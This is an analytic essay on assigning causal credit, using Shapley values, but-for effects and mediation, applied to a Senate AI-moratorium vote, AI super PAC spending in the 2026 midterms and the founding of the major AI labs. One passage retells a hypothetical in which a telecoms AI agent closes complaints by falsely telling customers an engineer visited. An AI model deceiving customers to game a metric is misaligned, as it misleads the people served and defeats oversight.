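The degree of responsibility measures how close each senator's vote came to having a but-for effect. It isn't a share, since 99 votes with a degree of 1/49 each add up to about 2, and 51 votes with a degree of 1 each add up to 51. The Shapley shares add up to 1, but only because the rule requires it.

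None of these numbers is much use to someone who has to decide before the vote. A lobbyist wondering whether to spend a week on one senator needs to know the chance that exactly 50 of the other 99 will vote yes, in which case that senator's vote would decide the result. If each of the others independently has a 50% chance of voting yes, that chance is about 8%. If each has a 60% chance, it falls to 1.3%.

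### Votes that follow other votes

The 99 votes depended on one another, though all of this arithmetic treats them as separate events. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If everyone on the Democratic side wanted the ban gone, the amendment needed four Republicans, and in June about four had come out against the ban. The contest was over a handful of senators, and most of the Republican votes came after it had ended. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said the lopsided count was a way to save face once the ban was lost, and Mowshowitz believed him.

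If so, the degree of responsibility is badly misleading. Suppose the true division was 51 to 49, which would give Blackburn a degree of 1. If 48 senators on the losing side then joined the winners for show, her degree would drop to 1/49, even though her own action was the same and the ban was defeated for the same reason.

Blackburn's vote did not change the outcome, but her withdrawal from the compromise may have had a large effect, because other senators' votes seem to have depended on it. Suppose the ban would have had a 70% chance of surviving if she had stood by the compromise. Her withdrawal would then have lowered that chance by about 70 percentage points, to nearly zero.

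Even this depends on the comparison, since Blackburn could walk away from the compromise only because she had made it. Compared with opposing the ban throughout, making a deal and then breaking it may have had no effect on the result, and it made the ban more likely for a day.

The same 70 points may also belong to whoever changed her mind. If Bannon and the groups that found the loophole were both needed to make her abandon the deal, each has an effect of 70 points, the same as hers. If either could have moved her without the other, each has an effect of zero. Public accounts of that weekend don't settle whether both were needed, and everyone who gave one had a reason to prefer that version.

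### Causes one by one, or only together

It seems odd that every vote had an effect of zero when together the votes defeated the ban. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in the case of two huntsmen who shoot one person, and of two rocks that hit a window together when either alone would have broken it.

Mackie thought that in such cases the two causes bring about the effect only as a pair. Lewis at first set these cases aside because he thought people had no firm opinions about them for a theory to match. He later suggested that the larger event made up of both causes might be the cause even when neither part is. At first sight this fits the Senate vote, because removing all 99 votes together does change the result.

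But it is hard to say which larger event to pick. Any 51 of the yes votes were enough to pass the amendment, and there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 51 votes from 99. Any 49 switches would have defeated it, and there are about as many ways to choose those. Under the Halpern–Pearl test, by which SB 53 caused the first state law, each of those groups of 49 is a cause, but no single vote is.

Schaffer defended the opposite view in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003). He thinks each rock is a cause because it is connected to the breaking glass just as it would have been if it had come alone. He also points out that surplus causes are everywhere. For example, half of a brick that breaks a window would usually have been enough to break it. Anyone who denies that the halves are causes has to explain how the whole brick can be one. Strevens's defence of Mackie also implies that each yes vote in the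 Senate was a cause, because each is an essential part of some true list of 51 yes votes that needn't include the other 48.

Schaffer's view is more convincing for votes, since a clerk counts each one the same way whether or not there is a surplus. It makes Cruz's vote a cause of his own provision's defeat, which sounds absurd but is harmless as long as nobody assumes that every cause deserves a particular amount of credit. The dispute is over who belongs on the list of causes. Someone who sides with Mackie can credit the Senate as an institution without dividing the credit further, while someone who sides with Schaffer must count 99 senators as causes and still needs a way to compare them.

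### More or less of a cause

Most people would say that Blackburn did more to defeat the ban than a senator who followed the crowd. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman defends such comparisons, and his *"More of a Cause"* (2018) sorts the proposed measures into two families. *Dependence measures* are based on the difference a cause makes, so they tend to give low scores to causes with backups. An event's causes are together enough to bring it about, and *production measures* are based on how much each contributes to that. Suppose three people push a car over a cliff, one of them supplying half the force, when any two could have done it. A dependence measure may give all three a score of zero, while a production measure can give half the credit to the person who supplied half the force.

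Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causation doesn't come in degrees. If she is right, the comparison between Blackburn and her colleagues must be about something else. A historian can still say that Blackburn affected the result in more ways than they did, because her withdrawal influenced their votes and she then cast her own.

Sartorio's view is harder to accept when the effect is a quantity. If one advertisement wins a candidate 1,000 votes and another wins 5,000, it seems natural to say that the second contributed more to the total. She could answer that the second simply caused something bigger. Both descriptions give a historian the same figures, so the choice between them matters little. But most claims about elections concern seats, and winning a seat is a yes-or-no outcome that can't be divided into bigger and smaller parts.

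### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Several *super PACs* campaigned over AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending on these AI campaigns at $72.3 million by November 6, with $27.9 million from committees on the industry's side and $44.4 million from committees that want stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

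The biggest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Two newer committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

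Each group could cite a winning record at some point. After the early primaries, Fox News reported a string of wins for Leading the Future and named the next three candidates it would back, all in districts that Fox called reliably Republican. One of them, Aaron Flint in Montana, lost in November, as did Leading the Future's candidates in its two other competitive races. Brad Carson of Public First said "We showed our might," and his organisation called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with a record of "11 for 11", meaning that every candidate they opposed in the general election lost.

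Committees consider who is likely to win when they choose candidates, so counting winners does not measure the committees' effect. The spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed 86 wins in 93 races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

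A committee with no influence could do nearly as well. If each of the 74 favourites had a 98% chance of winning and each of the other 18 candidates had a 50% chance, regardless of spending, the expected number of wins would be 72.5 + 9 = 81.5 out of 92, or 89%.

Losing records are no better as evidence. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the two industries' committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4. But committees often send the most money to allies in trouble, who might have lost by more without it. Leading the Future's three defeats are even weaker evidence, because the group would have had a one-in-eight chance of losing all three races if each had been even and its money had had no effect.

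The "11 for 11" record counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both committees' lists, so the committees beat ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. If each of the ten had an 80% chance of losing without the committees' spending, all ten would have lost anyway about 11% of the time. With a 90% chance each, that rises to 35%. These figures treat the races as independent, but one national swing affected them all, which made a sweep more likely.

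Public First's network supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the network's support.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records that favoured rapid AI development. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If that share was also around 87%, such a record made no visible difference to who lost.

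### Votes add up, seats don't

Suppose the same three causes help the Democrat in each of three districts. A national swing adds 5,000 votes to the Democrat's margin, a local quarrel over a data centre adds 2,000, and a committee's advertisements add 1,000. The effects don't interact, so together they add 8,000. The districts differ only in what the Democrat's margin would have been without the three causes.

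| Margin without the three causes | Margin with all three | Result without the advertisements | Result without the quarrel | Result without the swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | +7,500 | win | win | win |
| −4,000 | +4,000 | win | win | loss |
| −7,500 | +500 | loss | loss | loss |

The division of the 8,000 votes is well defined and the same in every district, with 62.5% going to the swing, 25% to the quarrel and 12.5% to the advertisements. But the but-for effects on the seat add up to zero in the first district, one in the second and three in the third. The committee would probably announce that it had won all three races, although it decided only one. As with the cancer rates, whether the effects add up depends on the scale. Here they add up when measured in votes but not in seats, and the rules of the election require measuring in seats.

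So a committee's contribution is best measured in votes, most reliably by choosing at random which people a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose was zero. They found persuasion only in rare circumstances. Contact long before election day had some effect, but it faded. Campaigns also changed some minds when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Persuasion is also easier in primaries, where party labels can't guide voters.

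Advertisements had a slightly larger effect in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). They ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, seeing an advertisement moved people's voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Even if the effect were real, lasted until election day and reached every voter, it would shift the margin by 1.4 points, enough to decide only very close races. Voters know less about candidates for the House than about candidates for president, so advertisements may have a larger effect in House races.

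AI might also be one of the exceptions. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community, which makes supporting one a very unpopular position. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat even though committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham. That money may have lost Graham votes by giving Andrews something to attack. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns only one race and no experiment tested it.

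Asking voters what moved them doesn't settle the question either. In one poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people named other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. A voter can name several major factors, so these percentages overlap, as the attributable fractions of a disease do.

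Most of the AI money was spent where it could hardly have decided a seat in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much more had gone to the primary for New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, finished a close second. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and three other AI committees spent nearly $19 million to support him (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

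Both campaigns could have had large effects that nearly cancelled out, and the result would look much the same as if neither had had any. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If the outcome of interest is that the district chose someone who favours AI rules, a win by either man would have produced it. Bores said that the contest had brought AI to the forefront of politics, an outcome that Leading the Future's money may have helped to bring about. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

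### Who turned the public against AI?

Some opponents of the AI safety movement give it more credit than its own committees claim. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called Anthropic "principally responsible" for what he saw as a frenzy of state regulation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced the fear of human extinction from AI to organisations funded by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The strongest form of this complaint is that this one network is responsible for the public's whole turn against AI.

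The dates count against the strongest form of the claim. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, well before anyone founded an AI super PAC. In those months ChatGPT was spreading and safety researchers were publishing open letters about the risk of extinction. The network may therefore deserve some credit for the rise, but the timing doesn't show how much.

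The voters who opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026 also had other reasons. People who live near a planned data centre worry about their electricity bills and water without any prompting from a charity. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised the construction of data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for", which might take people's jobs and "maybe kill us all". The safety movement did much to spread the fear that AI might kill everyone, but it has a weaker claim to credit for the other worries.

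The safety movement's influence is easier to find in what politicians proposed than in who won. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, had called for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Leading the Future ended up spending $200,000 in support of a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Even without the safety movement, voters might well have turned against data centres, but it is hard to think who else would have given a Senate candidate a policy on superintelligence.

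## The founding of the AI labs: channels that cause one another

Writing about superintelligence also helped create the companies that politicians now want to regulate. Between 2010 and 2021, people who had read or met the early writers on AI risk founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Here the channels caused one another, because the ideas attracted people who founded institutions, and the institutions then spread and changed the ideas.

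The two writers mentioned most often are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI much cleverer than people could escape their control. The evidence that the labs owe their existence to either of them is uneven.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders wanted to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. One founder, Shane Legg, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he first came to expect AGI to arrive in the 2020s. According to TIME, Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a PhD in AI. He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, and they founded DeepMind the next year with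 Mustafa Suleyman. So at least one founder got his belief in AGI from Kurzweil, who was optimistic about the technology.

Yudkowsky's best-known contribution was introducing Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, the two met at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. At a party at Thiel's home, according to Business Insider, Hassabis talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight because he knew that Thiel loved chess. Thiel invited Hassabis and his co-founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

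Hassabis said he had prepared for that meeting for a year. Someone that determined would probably have found another way to reach Thiel without the conference and Yudkowsky's introduction. Thiel's money would have been harder to replace, because almost everyone else Hassabis pitched to said no, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026).

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, often appears in the same story. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* describes his four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009 and calls Tallinn an early supporter and board member of DeepMind. But Tallinn's fund invested only after the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company, so his money didn't launch the company.

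### OpenAI

The evidence is best for OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

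Those first emails name Google as the worry and don't mention any book. But Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman had praised it on his blog in February 2015. Fortune (2020) reports that Bostrom's views influenced Musk, who also gave money to Bostrom's institute, and a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* says that both men met Bostrom in 2015. They clearly knew the book's argument before they acted. It is reasonable to infer that it moved them, but the emails don't show what they would have done without it.

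Musk told a more personal story in court, tracing OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). He recalled Page saying it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). This story is compatible with Bostrom's influence, because the conversation would hardly have mattered to someone who had never worried about AI replacing people. Musk had a financial reason to put himself at the centre of events, and the jury never ruled on his account because it rejected his claims on the grounds that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence for a plainer version, in which Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and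 Facebook.

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, helped cause the founding of OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In an email listed in The Tech Emails Files, colleagues said they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". The early writing on AI risk may therefore have influenced OpenAI both through Bostrom's readers and through DeepMind, whose founder met his investor at Yudkowsky's conference.

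The emails also show people joining for something other than pay. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each, plus stock from Y Combinator, while one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Altman wrote that they all seemed to be "motivated by the mission". But he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the day after its launch. The mission included building AGI as well as making it safe, so these choices are better evidence that researchers were drawn to building AGI than that they were persuaded by warnings about its dangers.

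Once OpenAI existed, it began to change the ideas behind it, as its need to hire became part of the case for openness. Its founders had argued that spreading AI widely would be safer than letting one company control it. Within a month of the launch, someone sent Musk a blog post arguing that open research could help a careless group build a dangerous system. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment.

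### Anthropic

Anthropic launched in 2021 with $124 million and described itself as an AI safety company, according to the newsletter Thoughts in Between. Most of its founders had worked at OpenAI, and its investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Semafor reports that Tallinn had met Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, through MIRI.

People usually infer from what the group built next that it left OpenAI over safety. That is plausible, but disagreements about strategy or management could have led to the same departures. Anthropic could probably have raised its money from other investors. Tallinn has argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. His argument is much more plausible for 2021 than for 2010.

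| Link | Documented or reported | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil to DeepMind | Legg says the book gave him his forecast | Legg would not have pursued AGI without it |
| Yudkowsky to DeepMind | Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, and Thiel invested | They would not have met otherwise |
| Bostrom to OpenAI | Musk and Altman praised his book before founding the lab | They would not have founded it without the book |
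| DeepMind to OpenAI | Musk and Altman wrote about their fear of Google and DeepMind | Google would have worried them less without DeepMind |
| OpenAI to Anthropic | Most of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI | They left over safety |

The middle column records who met whom, what they read and what they wrote. Most of the right-hand column concerns what would have happened otherwise, which a but-for effect depends on.

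### Total, direct and mediated effects

Suppose an idea X leads to an institution M, and both affect an outcome Y, such as the amount of useful safety research in a year. X and M are 1 when present and 0 when absent. The institution exists exactly when the idea does, so M = X, and

Y = 2X + 3M + 5XM.

The *total effect* of the idea is the difference in Y between a world with the idea and a world without it, including any effect the idea has by changing whether the institution exists. Y is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 with the idea and 0 without it, so the total effect is 10.

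The *direct effect* is what the idea adds when the institution stays as it would have been without the idea. Here that means there is no institution, and Y rises from 0 to 2 through people who read about the idea and work on it by themselves.

The *mediated effect* is the part of the effect that passes through the institution. To measure the institution's own contribution, we put it in place without the idea. Y then rises from 0 to 3, perhaps because a well-equipped lab does some useful work even if nobody there has heard of the idea.

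That accounts for 5 of the 10 units. The other 5 exist only when both causes are present, such as research by a safety team that needs the idea to know what to study and the lab to study it in. Adding the idea first and the institution second gives increases of 2 and then 8. In the opposite order, the increases are 3 and then 7. The 5 shared units can therefore be assigned to either path or split equally between them.

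| Where the remaining 5 units go | Direct path | Path through the institution |
|---|---|---|
| All to the institution's path | 2 | 8 |
| All to the direct path | 7 | 3 |
| Half to each | 4.5 | 5.5 |

All three rows describe the same history and add up to 10. The equations fix that total and its separate parts of 2, 3 and 5, but the institution's path can receive anything from 30% to 80% of the credit, depending on which convention is used.

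The idea's total effect depends on how likely the institution was to exist without it. If somebody would have founded the same institution anyway, Y would have been 3 without the idea, so the idea's total effect would be 7. None of that effect would be mediated, because the idea made no difference to whether the institution existed. If there was a 50% chance that somebody would have founded the institution anyway, the expected total effect would be 8.5. Much of the argument over DeepMind and OpenAI is about how large this chance was.

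An institution can change the idea that inspired it. To keep the causal chain from becoming circular, each stage needs its own dated variable. For example, "Bostrom's argument in 2014" can cause "OpenAI in 2015", which can cause "what researchers believed about openness in 2016".

### Counting the same change twice

A history of the safety movement might credit the idea with its total effect of 10 and the institution with its but-for effect of 8, since removing the institution while keeping the idea lowers Y from 10 to 2. These credits add up to 18, although removing both causes lowers Y by only 10. The sum is 8 too high because the idea's total effect already includes the institution's effect.

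Interaction explains only 5 of those 8 units. The other 3 come from the chain itself and would remain even if the effects were additive. Without the last term, Y = 2X + 3M. The direct path then carries 2 units and the institution's path carries 3, and this division by path is well defined. But the idea's total effect is 5 and the institution's is 3, so adding them gives 8 when the joint effect is only 5. The sum includes the same 3 units twice because the idea and the institution both lie on the path that carries them.

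Longer causal chains make overcounting worse. If a book inspired a conference, the conference produced an investor and the investor made a lab possible, a funder who added up the but-for effects of all four could count the lab's work four times.

### Does causation carry along a chain?

David Lewis treats causation as *transitive*, meaning that if A caused B and B caused C, then A caused C. In a well-known counterexample, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking saved her life, but it would be strange to say that the boulder saved her life, because without it she would have been in no danger.

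OpenAI's history may contain a similar sequence. Musk wrote in 2016 that he and the other founders had created the lab to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. Suppose that early writing on AI risk helped DeepMind get started, that Google's ownership of DeepMind frightened Musk and Altman into founding OpenAI, and that OpenAI then prevented a monopoly. An admirer could follow this chain and credit the writing with preventing the monopoly. But the writing would also have helped create the danger, as the boulder did.

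We can check this by skipping the intermediate links in the chain and asking how concentrated control of AI would have been if nobody had written about the risk. Google had other strong AI researchers, so it might have dominated AI even without DeepMind. In that case the writing would deserve some credit after all.

Even when causation does carry along a chain, the effect usually shrinks, so three fairly strong links can easily produce a weak overall effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that Yudkowsky's conference raised the chance of Thiel's investment by 40 percentage points, the investment raised DeepMind's chance of surviving by 60 points, and DeepMind's survival raised the chance of OpenAI's founding by 50 points. If each event affected the later ones only through the next, the conference raised the chance of OpenAI by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 points.

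### A history without the worriers

In 2025 David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, wrote an alternative history in which these ideas never reached the founders. In his version, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but sell them as dull office software and see little reason to pay for training on human feedback.

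By 2025, their best models have had about as much training as GPT-3.5. A telecoms company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and the industry responds to such incidents with better monitoring, but nobody asks what a more capable agent might do. Then companies discover how well larger models work and spend billions on them, using chips from 2027. By 2028, people are handing control of much of the economy to systems that hardly anyone has tried to make safe. Manheim said plainly that a story isn't evidence, but he used this one to argue that without safety-minded labs, AI development might start later and then move faster and more dangerously.

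One reader thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a cultural event, and Kurzweil and others were predicting when computers would match people. This reader guessed that AI progress would be six months to a year behind, with less attention to catastrophe. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions sped up deals that other people would have made a little later. Kurzweil's influence on Legg supports this objection.

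Manheim replied that people too easily assume technology is predetermined. Solar power stagnated for a couple of decades when excitement and investment declined, and Microsoft and Facebook might never have concentrated on language models. Altman's recollections in Fortune (2025) support Manheim's case a little. He says it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If so, few people could have replaced the founders, though founders have an obvious reason to remember themselves as rare.

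Another reader suggested that companion chatbots such as Replika could have led to large language models and then to public alarm when users came to harm. Manheim answered that Replika's early technology scaled badly, and that the company soon replaced it with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The reader also conceded that harm from companion chatbots might not have led to serious work on safety, since little had followed from the behaviour of Meta's chatbots.

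Manheim and his first critic also imagined removing different things. Manheim removed three labs, several famous scientists' concern and almost everyone's belief in AGI, so his story describes their joint effect. The critic removed two writers and anyone who would have filled the same role. A delay of six months to a year is believable for the critic's change, but we can infer little from it about Manheim's. Neither history shows what would have happened if only Yudkowsky had been absent, since someone else might have made the same arguments.

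### Credit and blame along one chain

Some critics accuse people who feared AI of making the race to build AGI start earlier and run faster by introducing DeepMind to its first investor, inspiring OpenAI and putting money into Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz funds, also awarded OpenAI $30 million. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reports that Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, though it suggests that Altman may have been teasing. Yudkowsky said he had cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation.

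Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that companies indifferent to the danger would otherwise have led the field. Some add that starting early was safer, because researchers could study weak models before chips were powerful enough for a sudden leap. Critics answer that the race after ChatGPT also increased investment in chips, so the labs may have hastened the arrival of powerful hardware. One defender accepted this and still preferred the early start, arguing that gradual progress gives more time to understand each generation of models. That argument depends on the claim that safety research needs working models to study, which critics who favour more theoretical work deny.

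Legg told Patel that DeepMind's net effect on safety and capabilities was hard to judge. Around 2013, DeepMind's first safety researcher agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. Legg thought the company's safety papers had since given the subject some credibility. Tallinn observed in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* that people could by then discuss AI safety publicly without being ostracised. Legg also believed DeepMind had accelerated AI capabilities, though he said many of the advances "would have happened before too long anyway".

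The critics and the defenders both rely on the claim that the writing influenced the founders, who then started the labs. If the labs would have appeared without the writing, the critics can't blame the writers for the race, and the defenders can't credit them with everything that safety teams did inside the labs. Otherwise, the writers get a large share of both the blame and the credit.

It is easy to compare an idea's total benefit with its direct harm, or the reverse, without noticing. In the earlier example, the idea's total benefit is 10 and its direct benefit is 2. Suppose the institution also does 4 units of harm by speeding up the race, and the idea does none directly. A defender who credits the idea with 10 and counts no harm makes this mistake, as does a critic who charges it with 4 but credits it with only 2. The fair comparisons are 10 against 4 for total effects, or 2 against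 0 for direct effects.

Judging credit and blame by the same standard can still produce different amounts of each. Someone may believe that, without the early writers, another company would have built the same models a year later and hired no safety researchers. That person can consistently credit the writers with the safety teams and blame them for only a year of acceleration, because both judgments are based on the same alternative history.

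As an investor, Tallinn has faced the same problem. He denies that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money, but he accepts that the criticism has force when applied to everyone who reasons as he does. Each such investor may be replaceable while the group is not, much as no single senator's vote decided the result. By the same argument, if other investors would have replaced him, his money also gets little credit for any good that Anthropic has done.

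The writers also have a defence from legal theory. Hart and Honoré argue that a person is usually not responsible for what follows from someone else's free and informed choice, and nobody forced Altman and Musk to start a lab. That might excuse Yudkowsky from blame for OpenAI, but it would also deny him credit for every safety researcher OpenAI later hired.

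## The Shapley value: a proposal for dividing credit in full

Charities that measure their own influence can easily count one result several times. A history can do the same if it gives a book, a conference and an investor each full credit for the same lab. In 2018 Joey Savoie of Charity Science, a group that supported effective charities, gave an example. Someone hears about effective giving from Charity Science, signs the pledges of Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, and then donates $1,000 through GiveWell, which recommends charities. All four organisations count the $1,000 as their own achievement. If each spent $500 on attracting this donor, each can report raising $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

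Savoie wanted charities to publish their methods, make them more alike and let outsiders check the results. Halstead replied that the separate figures were correct and that the mistake was to add them. Others, including Nuño Sempere in *Shapley values* (2019), argued for figures that people could safely add. Sempere thought people should judge their work by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, instead of by its but-for effect.

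### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value credits each cause of an outcome with what it would add if the causes arrived one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The averaging is needed because a cause may add more in some orders than in others.

Suppose a safety project is worth 100 when an idea, a person and an institution are all present. Without the person, the institution's ordinary staff do the work less well and the project is worth 60. Every other combination is worth 0. The but-for effects are 100 for the idea, 40 for the person and 100 for the institution, which add up to 240.

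Three causes can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Idea adds | Person adds | Institution adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| idea, person, institution | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| idea, institution, person | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| person, idea, institution | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| person, institution, idea | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| institution, idea, person | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| institution, person, idea | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

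Each row adds up to 100, so the averages do too.

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. If there are n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of causes that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to S. The person adds 40 when the idea and the institution are already there, and nothing otherwise. This happens in 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 of the orders, so the person's value is 40/3 ≈ 13.3.

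### What the four axioms settle

Supporters of the Shapley value point out that it is the only rule with four appealing properties.

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the joint effect of all the causes.
- *Symmetry*: if two causes add the same amount to every set of the others, they get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: credit for two results together is the sum of the credit for each. If a laboratory's share is 10 flaws in January and 15 in February, its share for both months is 25.

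(Some authors call the last property additivity, but it concerns adding up results and holds whether or not the causes are additive.)

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out the proof that no other rule has all four properties. The proof also shows how the rule works. It starts with simple value tables, in which the outcome is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Causes outside the group get nothing, by the null player property. The members get equal shares, by symmetry, and those shares add up to 1, by efficiency. Every other value table is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines its shares.

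The safety project is the sum of two such tables. One has 60 units that require both the idea and the institution, and the other has 40 that require all three causes. Splitting the 60 equally between two causes gives 30 each, and splitting the 40 equally among three gives 13.3 each. The idea and the institution therefore get 43.3 each, and the person gets 13.3.

The facts of the case fix the 60 and the 40, but the equal splits come from the symmetry axiom. That axiom gives two causes equal credit when the table shows no difference between them, though they may differ in ways the table omits, such as cost, effort, risk or which came first. The theorem proves that anyone who accepts the four axioms and a particular value table must also accept the Shapley shares. It doesn't prove that credit has to obey the axioms, and it doesn't determine how to fill in the table or which causes to list. Manheim,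 who wrote the alternative history without the early AI safety writers, called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. But he acknowledged in a footnote that someone must first decide, for example, whether credit goes to groups or to individuals.

Without symmetry, a rule can give more weight to some orders than to others. For example, it could count only the orders that fit the history. If the idea had to come first, only the first two rows of the table remain, and the shares are 0 for the idea, 20 for the person and 80 for the institution. The idea gets nothing because it achieves nothing by itself, even though the project was impossible without it.

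Sempere objects to such rules because they reward people for waiting. If Alice and Bob must both donate to make a project happen, Alice can wait until Bob has paid and then claim credit for the whole benefit. Giving every order equal weight removes that incentive. *Shapley values* attributes this independence from order to linearity, but it comes from symmetry, since a rule that always uses one fixed order also satisfies linearity.

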